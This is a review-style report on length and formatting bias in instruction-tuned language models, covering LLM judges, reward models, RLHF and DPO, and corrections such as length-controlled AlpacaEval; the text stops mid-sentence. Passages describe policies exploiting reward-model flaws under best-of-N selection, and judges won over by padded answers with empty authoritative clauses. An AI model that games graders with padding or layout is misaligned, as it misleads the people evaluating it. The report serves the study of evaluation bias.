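# Verbosity and Well-Structured Text as a Source of Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models

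## What is the bias, and what must one know to follow the evidence?

Instruction-tuned language models, which developers have trained to answer requests, often favour text because it is long or neatly laid out, regardless of its content. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Researchers call a preference for longer text length bias or verbosity bias. Layout bias is a preference for visible structure, such as headings, lists and bold type. These models now write answers, grade other models' answers and summarise documents for people, and the bias can do harm in any of these tasks.

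Take the question of which planet lies closest to the Sun. A model could reply in a sentence: Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun. Or it could reply like this:

- **Overview.** The question is which of the planets in the solar system lies closest to the Sun.
- **Answer.** The planet that lies closest to the Sun is Mercury.
- **Summary.** Of all the planets in the solar system, then, Mercury is the one closest to the Sun.

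The bulleted version contains only one fact, which the single sentence already gave. Someone may still prefer the bullets, perhaps for a slide. The preference becomes unfair when it is treated as a judgement of quality, as when a user asks a model which answer is more accurate or more useful and the model picks the bulleted one for its length and formatting. If the bulleted version said Venus instead of Mercury, a model with a strong enough bias would choose the wrong answer over the right one.

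A model can show such a preference as a grader, a reader or a writer. A grader, usually called an LLM (large language model) judge, picks the better of two answers or scores each one. Developers rely on LLM judges because human evaluation is expensive and slow, as Soumik notes in *Judging the Judges* (2026). The verdicts are often summarized as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons that one system wins.

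A language model acting as a reader works with source material such as search results, reports and tables of data. When two sources disagree, its answer has to rely on one of them, and their format can influence which one. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this risk with a medical case. Qwen3-8B received a doctor's preliminary notes as prose and the test results as a table, relied on the notes, and reached the wrong diagnosis. When it received the same results as a knowledge graph (a set of short subject–relation–object statements), it identified the raised blood sugar and reached the right diagnosis. The model favoured prose over the table in this case, so a layout bias need not favour the tidier text.

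A model acting as a writer shows the bias when it produces the three bullets about Mercury where one sentence would do. Evidence of the bias in one role doesn't establish whether it exists in the others. A model may write at length because its training rewarded length, and still give padded answers lower scores when it acts as a judge.

### How preferences get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After this training, it continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large untuned model that was given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments of unrelated web text.

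Instruction tuning continues the same next-word training on requests paired with good responses, until the model answers requests by default. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed. The training data had about 13,000 prompts, and hired contractors wrote the responses.

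Preference data record which of several answers someone preferred. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Language models can also supply these labels, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes cost as a main reason for using them. Any bias in the labeling model can then enter the data used to train another model.

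A reward model turns those choices into a score. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. Training pushes the number up for answers that people chose and down for answers they passed over. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

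Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people would choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal rewards give an even split. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give about 73%.

Suppose the reward model scores the bulleted Mercury answer 0.5 higher than the other answer only because it is longer. Sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model gives the longer answer a 62% chance of being preferred when it should give each answer 50%. The formula has no separate term for length. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer longer ones, for good reasons or bad, the reward model learns that preference along with everything else that influenced their choices and combines it all into one score.

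Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the model that writes the answers, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, partly because the reward model is only accurate for answers like the ones it was trained on.

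Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. If the pairs favour longer answers, the policy therefore still learns to favour them.

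In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This involves no further training. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes this danger.

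RLHF no longer dominates this later training. Developers combine it with instruction tuning and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Lambert writes that models learn style and hard-to-quantify human preferences mainly in the preference stage, and he lists length bias among that stage's unexpected difficulties.

### When a preference counts as bias

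A model's bias toward long answers is the part of its preference for them that remains when the content is held fixed. Picking long answers is not enough to show bias, because longer answers may be better. Lambert gives two replies to a question about sleeping better. The short one recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The long one has headings and numbered steps, and also covers morning light, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a clinician. A grader that chooses the long reply may be responding to the extra advice.

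*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a careful version of this standard for reward models. Length should make no difference to the reward when two answers are equally correct, and verbosity alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The test uses school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer, and a verbose correct answer that averages 477 words. *BiasScope* (2026) defines length bias to include a preference for shorter text as well as longer, if the preference disregards quality.

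An answer's layout is fairly easy to change without changing its content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a formatting pattern, such as bold type or a list, and removed only the pattern, producing 200 pairs for each pattern. An impartial grader should favour the patterned version about half the time, counting ties as half a win.

An answer's length cannot be changed on its own, because adding 200 words also changes what is written. The longer answer deserves to win if the new words carry facts, but arguably deserves to lose if they are padding.

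Soumik built both kinds of pair. In 50 of them, one answer is an expansion about 2.8 times as long as the other, and the correct verdict is "tie". In another 25, one answer is complete and the other is mechanically cut off, so the judge should prefer the longer one. The bias score on the expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1. The judges evidently differed, and none of them chose by length alone. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, while every judge in the study chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the cut-off pairs.

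Soumik reads Claude's negative score as sensitivity to filler. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with treating "tie" as the unbiased verdict, because if padding is a fault, a good judge should score somewhat below zero. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is also a net difference of only six verdicts. Scores near zero on this kind of test are therefore weak evidence.

An easier way to measure length bias requires no rewritten answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits an existing set of comparisons by whether the preferred answer is the longer or the shorter one, then subtracts the judge's accuracy on the "shorter" group from its accuracy on the "longer" group. A judge with 80% accuracy on the "longer" group and 60% on the "shorter" group has a length bias of 20 percentage points. However, the two groups contain different questions, and the pairs in which the shorter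 answer is preferred may be harder for reasons other than length. More informative answers also tend to be longer, so a preference for informative answers will also show up as length bias.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites many studies in which reward models' scores track length independently of content quality. It also warns that reducing length across the board can remove information people wanted.

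### The other meaning of "format bias"

Zhang and colleagues use "format bias" to mean what this report calls layout bias, a preference between two texts. Other work uses the phrase for how well a model performs a task when asked for output in a particular format. Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, gave several models multiple-choice questions and varied only the form of the reply. Mistral-7B averaged 58.69% accuracy when it had to give the letter of its choice and 4.22% when it had to write out the choice itself.

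They measure format bias as the variance of accuracy across formats. For ChatGPT, the variance across seven ways of marking off the final answer was 235 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Better prompting and some extra training brought the variance below 1. The accuracies are estimates because the researchers score only the answers that followed the format and extrapolate to the rest, which becomes unreliable when few answers follow it.

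In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured this effect by asking ten models for answers in JSON and XML (two notations that software reads easily), Markdown or LaTeX, and comparing the results with free prose. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. When only the prompt requested the format, the three newer of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy or gained some. Most of the loss in the open models came from the request for a format rather than from software that forced the output to follow it.

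One check by Lee and colleagues shows how easily the two meanings are confused. An LLM judge gave lower scores to writing in LaTeX, which could have reflected a bias against the layout. But when they removed the markup and had the judge score the plain text, the scores hardly changed, so the writing itself had got worse.

Liu and colleagues use "format bias" to describe a model that gives undue weight to evidence in some formats over others, when the evidence may be prose, tables, infoboxes or knowledge graphs. As in Zhang and colleagues' usage, the bias is a preference, but here it is held by the model reading the evidence rather than by a grader.

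### Misplaced trust

Trust is misplaced when confidence in a text exceeds what the text's accuracy warrants. The idea comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examined how trust guides people's reliance on systems too complex for them to understand fully. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies Lee and See's scheme to language models. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust falls short of it. A person who believes 90% of a chatbot's answers when 60% are right overtrusts it, and someone who ignores it altogether may be undertrusting it.

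Trust is an attitude, distinct from acting on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reserve "overreliance" for behaviour, such as accepting a wrong output or delegating a task one should not. A hurried programmer may paste in code without much faith in it. Studies of people's stated confidence can therefore disagree with studies of their behaviour without either being wrong. With language models in particular, Ibrahim and colleagues worry that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

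For human readers, a convenient measure is the calibration gap. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The gap is the difference between that estimate and the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer, which users normally don't see. In the paper's toy illustration, the model's confidence is 0.46 and the human's is 0.95.

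A calibration gap is not exactly the same as misplaced trust, because it compares users' confidence with the model's confidence rather than with the truth. If a model and its users are both 95% confident in answers that are right half the time, the gap is zero but the trust is still misplaced. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

Here, a model's trust in a source means how far the source observably sways its answer. That trust is misplaced when the model gives the source more weight than its accuracy or relevance justifies. Liu and colleagues give a model two conflicting claims, each with evidence in a different format, and count how often its answers follow each claim. They assigned formats at random, so format carried no information about which claim was true. Among answers that take one side, a split far from 50% therefore suggests that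 the format influenced the model. Outside the laboratory, format is sometimes informative. A well-kept table may come from a more careful publisher than a loose paragraph, and giving it some extra weight would then be justified.

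## Do models that grade answers favour the long and the formatted ones?

Researchers have tested LLM judges for length bias since at least 2023, when using one model to grade another was still new. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped to popularise the practice with MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. To test for length bias, they padded 23 answers containing numbered lists by repeating list items. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original. GPT-4 failed on fewer than 10% of the answers, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on more than 90%. All three judges always called two identical answers a tie, so they weren't simply guessing.

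Few real answers repeat a list, though. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on more natural text. A small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and GPT-4 chose between pairs of them. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer answers may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in a public dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

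They made this pattern into a score using an idea from research on fairness, accuracy parity, which requires a judge to be equally accurate on two groups of cases. Here the groups are the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and the pairs in which they chose the shorter. The score measures the departure from parity:

length bias = (judge's disagreement rate when people chose the shorter answer) − (judge's disagreement rate when people chose the longer answer)

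Suppose the judge disagreed with people in 10 of the 100 pairs where they chose the longer answer, and in 45 of the 100 pairs where they chose the shorter one. The score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1, one that always picked the shorter would score −1, and one that picked at random would score about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, a much smaller gap than in the test with padded lists.

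A positive score doesn't prove bias, because people make mistakes too. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people spot the better answer 80% of the time, they will choose the longer answer 62 times (6 of them wrongly) and the shorter answer 38 times (14 of them wrongly). A perfect judge would disagree with 6 of the 62 choices and 14 of the 38, and would score 0.27. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may therefore come from errors in the human labels. This matters less for Saito and colleagues' purpose, which was to have a model's labels stand in for human ones, mistakes included. They also warn that a gap of five words counts the same as a gap of five hundred.

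### A word limit on news summaries

Another way to study length is to remove differences in length and see what happens to the verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using 200 Guardian science articles published between July and October 2025. Four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarised each article in at most a tenth of its length. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then read each article with two of its summaries and chose the better one. Each judge saw all six pairs of summaries for each article in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

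Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. Winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers, and the correlation between the length gap and the verdict was +0.25.

Zarei and colleagues then enforced the word limit with a loop called divide-verify-refine. The "divide" step breaks an instruction into requirements that a program can check, here only the word count. The program counts the words in a draft and accepts it if it is within 10% of the target. If not, the model receives the count, the target and the difference, and rewrites the summary. For a 1,000-word article the target is 100 words, so a 77-word draft would fail, and the feedback would include a note that the model could add 23 words of important detail. After five failed drafts the loop starts a new conversation with a lower stated limit, to discourage overlong drafts. After 100 failed drafts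 it stops and keeps the one closest to the target, which happened for only 4 of the 800 summaries.

When the judges compared the new summaries, the longer one won only about 57% of decided pairs, with individual judges ranging from 54.7% to 59.1%. Winners were now about one word longer than losers, and the correlation had fallen to +0.16.

Zarei and colleagues read this as removing most of the length bias. The drop is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, was driving the verdicts. But length alone may not explain how 13 or 14 words win three comparisons out of four. That is enough room for one more fact, such as how many patients took part in a trial, and a judge is right to reward the extra fact.

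Some drafts also differed in length more than the average suggests. If the average is based on the winner's length minus the loser's, every win by a shorter summary lowers it. The typical first draft from GLM-4.5-Air was only 23% of the target length, against 93% for GPT-OSS-120b. For a 1,000-word article with a 100-word target, that means 23 words against 93. The shorter summary can hardly cover as much of the article, so an unbiased judge should usually prefer the longer one.

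The loop can't separate length bias from a preference for informative summaries, because it changed the content along with the length. It prompted models with short drafts to add important details, so their summaries presumably gained facts as well as words. Under either explanation, the longer summary's advantage would then shrink. A cleaner test would lengthen the summaries without adding facts, or count the facts in each one. Even at equal length, the summaries may have differed in what they covered, and the judges' verdicts were least stable on informativeness.

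When the summaries were equally long, their position in the prompt also swayed the judges. Forced to choose a winner, the judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, so the "better" summary changed when the order did. They mostly favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suspect that position decides the verdict when a judge finds little else to separate the summaries. They collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether the word limit brought the verdicts closer to readers' preferences.

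### Padding and the appearance of substance

Soumik's expansion pairs, which are meant to add words but no new facts, come closer to holding content fixed. Like Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o (−0.04) was neutral, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. The test's flaw is that 16 of the 50 model-written expansions came out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer is the original.

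The kind of words added also matters. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built answers from true and false statements so they knew each answer's quality. They then lengthened some answers by attaching an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. For example, they might add "as extensive research has firmly established" to "Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun." When two answers were equally good, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time, but obvious filler made an answer less likely to be chosen. Xu and colleagues conclude that length bias depends on how substantial the text seems rather than on the number of words.

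This helps explain the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 rarely favoured lists padded with repetition but did favour long blog posts, whose extra sentences at least looked like content. It also means that a judge can pass a test that uses crude padding and still be vulnerable to better-written padding.

The bias can make a ranking inaccurate. Xu and colleagues asked judges to find the five fully correct answers in a pool of thirty, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B found only half of them. The researchers estimated its preference for elaboration at +1.78 in the Bradley-Terry formula, which means it would pick the more elaborate of two equally good answers 86% of the time. Collecting more verdicts didn't help, because they had the same bias.

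Length bias also appears in speech, which has no visible layout. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, converted chatbot conversations to audio and had models that accept audio input judge them. They looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as ties and whose lengths differed by at least five tokens (words or parts of words). Every judge they tested favoured the longer answer. Answers rated as ties can still differ in content, so a few of those choices may have been justified.

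The bias had little effect on Manakul and colleagues' overall results. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the competing systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular system benefited from the bias. Some evaluations will favour a particular system, though, because one that habitually gives long answers would gain a little in every close comparison.

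### Headings, bullets and bold type

Layout had a bigger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. For each of 50 questions, the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. They saw each pair in both orders. On the scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred Markdown, so a judge can favour formatted answers without favouring long ones.

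The preference depended on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version of every mathematics answer. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each of these figures rests on only 20 verdicts, but the pattern is reasonable because numbered steps can help someone follow a calculation and would usually spoil a story. Part of the measured bias could therefore be a sensible view about readability.

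To try to settle this, Soumik and another annotator each went through 30 of the pairs and picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose the Markdown answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. A third volunteer picked the first answer in all 30 pairs, and Soumik discarded those responses.

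Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 percentage points, which still leaves that figure far below those of the Gemini models. The bigger problem is that two people can't represent the readers of chatbot answers, particularly when one of them designed the study. They also agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Two other annotators who liked bullets could have closed most of the gap for Llama and perhaps for Claude. I would treat the comparison as a reason to run a larger study.

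Closely related models can also differ. GPT-4o was nearly neutral in Soumik's test, but GPT-4o-mini chose the Markdown version in every pair with equal content that Xu and colleagues tested.

A judge model's preference for formatting may change with the length of the text. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, showed three judges a correct answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet in front of it, and asked which version was more faithful to the source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 24% of the time for English answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for Turkish answers of 16 words or more. GLM-5.2's rate fell from about 90% on short answers to 65% on long ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted version.

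Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so Gemini's result could come from a tendency to pick one position rather than a bias against bullets. The short and long answers also came from different sources, and a software error cut off the short Turkish ones after a few words. DeepSeek's swing is still too large to ignore. A judge's layout score on one-word answers may not predict how it treats full paragraphs.

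### Which ways of judging help?

A length budget works only if the evaluator can have the answers rewritten. Someone who wants to compare answers as users would see them has to change the judging instead. Soumik compared a minimal prompt with several alternatives:

- **Position swap:** the judge sees the pair in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning along with its verdict.
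- **Step-by-step:** the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict.
- **Combined:** the judge uses the rubric and the step-by-step analysis, in both orders.

On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the combined protocol raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama's from 65.0% to 69.5%. It made almost no difference to Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. The rubric alone never added more than about two points. Gemini Flash with the combined protocol agreed with humans most often, at roughly a tenth of a cent per verdict.

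Better agreement did not mean less bias, however. Step-by-step analysis did weaken the preference for Markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude. But it tended to strengthen the preference for length, and so did the combined protocol:

| Judge | Length score, minimal prompt | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
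| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

A judge can agree more with people while becoming more partial to length, perhaps partly because people also favour longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for examining evaluation results, reports that longer answers in MT-Bench tended to win with both human annotators and LLM judges. A judge that shares this preference will match those annotators more often, whether or not the preference is justified.

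The best protocol also depends on the task. On LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Position swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because it turned correct verdicts into ties. The combined protocol had helped Llama on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

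Some newer models reason at length before answering, even without special prompting. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched this reasoning on and off in Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They had it judge pairs of right and wrong answers in which another model had lengthened the wrong one. Its consistency score was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Reasoning roughly doubled the computation, a far smaller increase than putting seven worked examples in the prompt.

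Part of that gain probably has little to do with length. On a set of difficult chat questions that nobody had lengthened, reasoning raised the same judge's accuracy from 60% to 79%, so it made the judge better in general. Reasoning may have helped here but increased the length preference in Soumik's test because a wrong answer contains an error that the judge can find. When two answers have the same content, there is no such error, and a longer analysis may just give the judge more reasons to like the longer answer.

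In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, rubrics worked best when the task had a definite policy. In safety comparisons, a rubric that spelled out what a proper refusal looks like raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%.

In further tests on their length-matched summaries, Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and had it write a short assessment of each summary before comparing them. When the judge gave a separate verdict for each criterion, the two changes together cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, but the judges also chose a winner less often. They called half to two-thirds of the comparisons equal in both orders, and consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29%. Since the summaries already had similar lengths, the experiment doesn't show whether these changes reduce length bias.

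A prompt can also warn the judge about these biases. The prompts in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) define verbosity bias and formatting bias and tell the judge to be aware of them. Such a warning doesn't indicate how much of a long answer's appeal is undeserved, and a judge that already favours short answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, could penalise useful detail.

### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

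Evaluators can also adjust the judge's verdicts statistically without changing the judge, as length-controlled win rates do. A natural method is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula, estimate it from the verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate this term if each answer has its own quality and a fixed length.

Suppose a long answer beats a short one about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in the formula. The long answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the two answers may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The ambiguity remains in a larger pool, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not remove it, because one can add any amount to the quality of every long answer, subtract the same amount from the length effect, and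 leave every prediction unchanged.

Statistical software will still return a number, because the method assumes that length and quality are unrelated. The correction works well when that is true. In artificial pools that Xu and colleagues built to meet this assumption, it raised the share of the best answers that Llama-3.1-8B found from 50% to 82%. When longer answers are better, the correction removes part of the score that reflects their quality. The correlation between length and quality at which it began to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. Even for a simulated judge with no bias, the correction reduced the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

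Xu and colleagues offer two ways around the problem, both of which require information beyond the judge's ordinary verdicts. If the evaluator can write a terse and an elaborated version of each answer with the same content, any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the elaboration. Otherwise, the evaluator can collect at least ten trusted labels and apply the correction only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those labels.

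### Do newer judges still have these preferences?

Soumik ran the experiments in spring 2025, and most of the judges described so far are at least a year old. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The cheaper ones strongly favoured elaborated answers, and the most capable ones hardly did. Capability may not fully explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Soumik classes as a frontier model, had one of the highest length scores in that test.

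A larger audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), reports that the bias has nearly vanished. It tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

That figure is hard to accept. People tended to prefer the longer answers in MT-Bench, and these judges chose the same winner as people in 79% to 85% of the pairs that had a human winner. Even a judge with no length bias should then choose the longer answer more often than not and show a clearly positive correlation. The correlation is also near zero for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the elaborated answer every time in Xu and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. The calculation may be hiding the relationship, so the audit is weak evidence that newer judges have lost the bias.

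*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found that a judge gave lower scores to agents that wrote more. The judge, GPT-5, rated how fairly customer-service agents had handled complaints, and the pattern held after the analysis allowed for differences between agents and between scenarios. GPT-5 may have penalised wordy replies, but the analysis counted all the words an agent wrote in a conversation. Complaints that go badly tend to take longer to deal with, and would deserve low ratings anyway.

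The best evidence of length bias therefore concerns inexpensive judges such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, along with Llama 3.3-70B and the Gemini 2.5 models in Soumik's test. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed little or no length bias until Soumik asked them to reason first. Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models strongly preferred Markdown, while Llama 3.3-70B preferred it moderately and GPT-4o slightly. There is little evidence on formatting bias in newer models, and none of these tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026. The cheap judges still matter a great deal, because low cost is the main reason for using a model to grade answers in bulk.

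## Is the longer, tidier answer simply the better one?

A judge that prefers the longer answer may be right, because longer answers are often more complete. If completeness usually explains the preference, correcting for length would penalize the most helpful models.

A similar defence applies to layout. Educational psychologists study "signalling", the use of headings, bold type and other cues to show readers what matters in a text. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that, on average, such cues helped people remember and apply material and made the work feel less demanding. The participants were learning from teaching materials rather than choosing between chatbot answers, but readers may still have a good reason to prefer a well-marked text.

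This defence can't explain every case. GPT-4o-mini chose answers padded with clauses that added no information. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment (how well a model behaves as its developers intend), which would be odd if their preferences simply reflected which models were better. It is harder to work out how much of the preference for longer, tidier answers is justified.

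### Desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to do this by splitting quality into two parts. They worked mainly with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers, and the result is a win rate against the baseline. Hu and colleagues assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to a sum:

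quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows as answers get longer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer cannot be predicted from the instruction. On this account, longer answers win because they usually contain more information, not because the judge prefers length itself.

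To test the first part, Hu and colleagues varied desirability while keeping the entropy about the same. They told GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, abusive, or full of broad and unrelated detail. These answers all won far fewer than half of their comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers. So did an ordinary answer pasted three times, which added length but no new information. Answers written to be logical won more than half.

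For the second part, they asked GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, with no other requirements. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. Entropy was lowest for the concise answers and highest for the detailed ones.

The tripled answer is good evidence that the judge wasn't responding to length alone. But entropy is a poor measure of useful information, because it also rises when a model adds an irrelevant or false fact. Asking for detail probably also changes an answer's layout and tone. The experiments therefore suggest that something that usually accompanies length affects the judge's verdicts, but they don't establish that the judge gives it the right weight.

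In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the task didn't require it. The formula can't account for this, because in it more information always means higher quality.

Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote baseline answers in five length bands (up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000), and each tested answer is compared with a baseline from its own band. People's preferences became less extreme, with detailed answers winning 56.0% of human comparisons instead of 61.6% and concise answers winning 29.6% instead of 10.8%. The judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of the human ones. The bands are wide, though, so a 40-word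 answer could still be compared with a 190-word one.

AdapAlpaca also gives a rough idea of how much length adds to a model's apparent progress. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which made their answers longer. The largest model gained 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, and the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. Between a sixth and a third of the improvement disappeared when the compared answers were similar in length.

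### Setting the length term to zero

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length alone, because people had shown a similar preference in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could gain places by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded with a statistical correction that needs no new answers or verdicts. They fit this formula to the judge's existing verdicts:

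P(judge prefers m to b) = sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The θ terms are the general strengths of the tested model m and the baseline b. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. The middle term accounts for the length gap, which is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that gap. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a very large gap counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient φ, which Dubois and colleagues estimate separately for each tested model, measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length.

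They then set the length gap to zero and calculate the win rate again from the other two terms:

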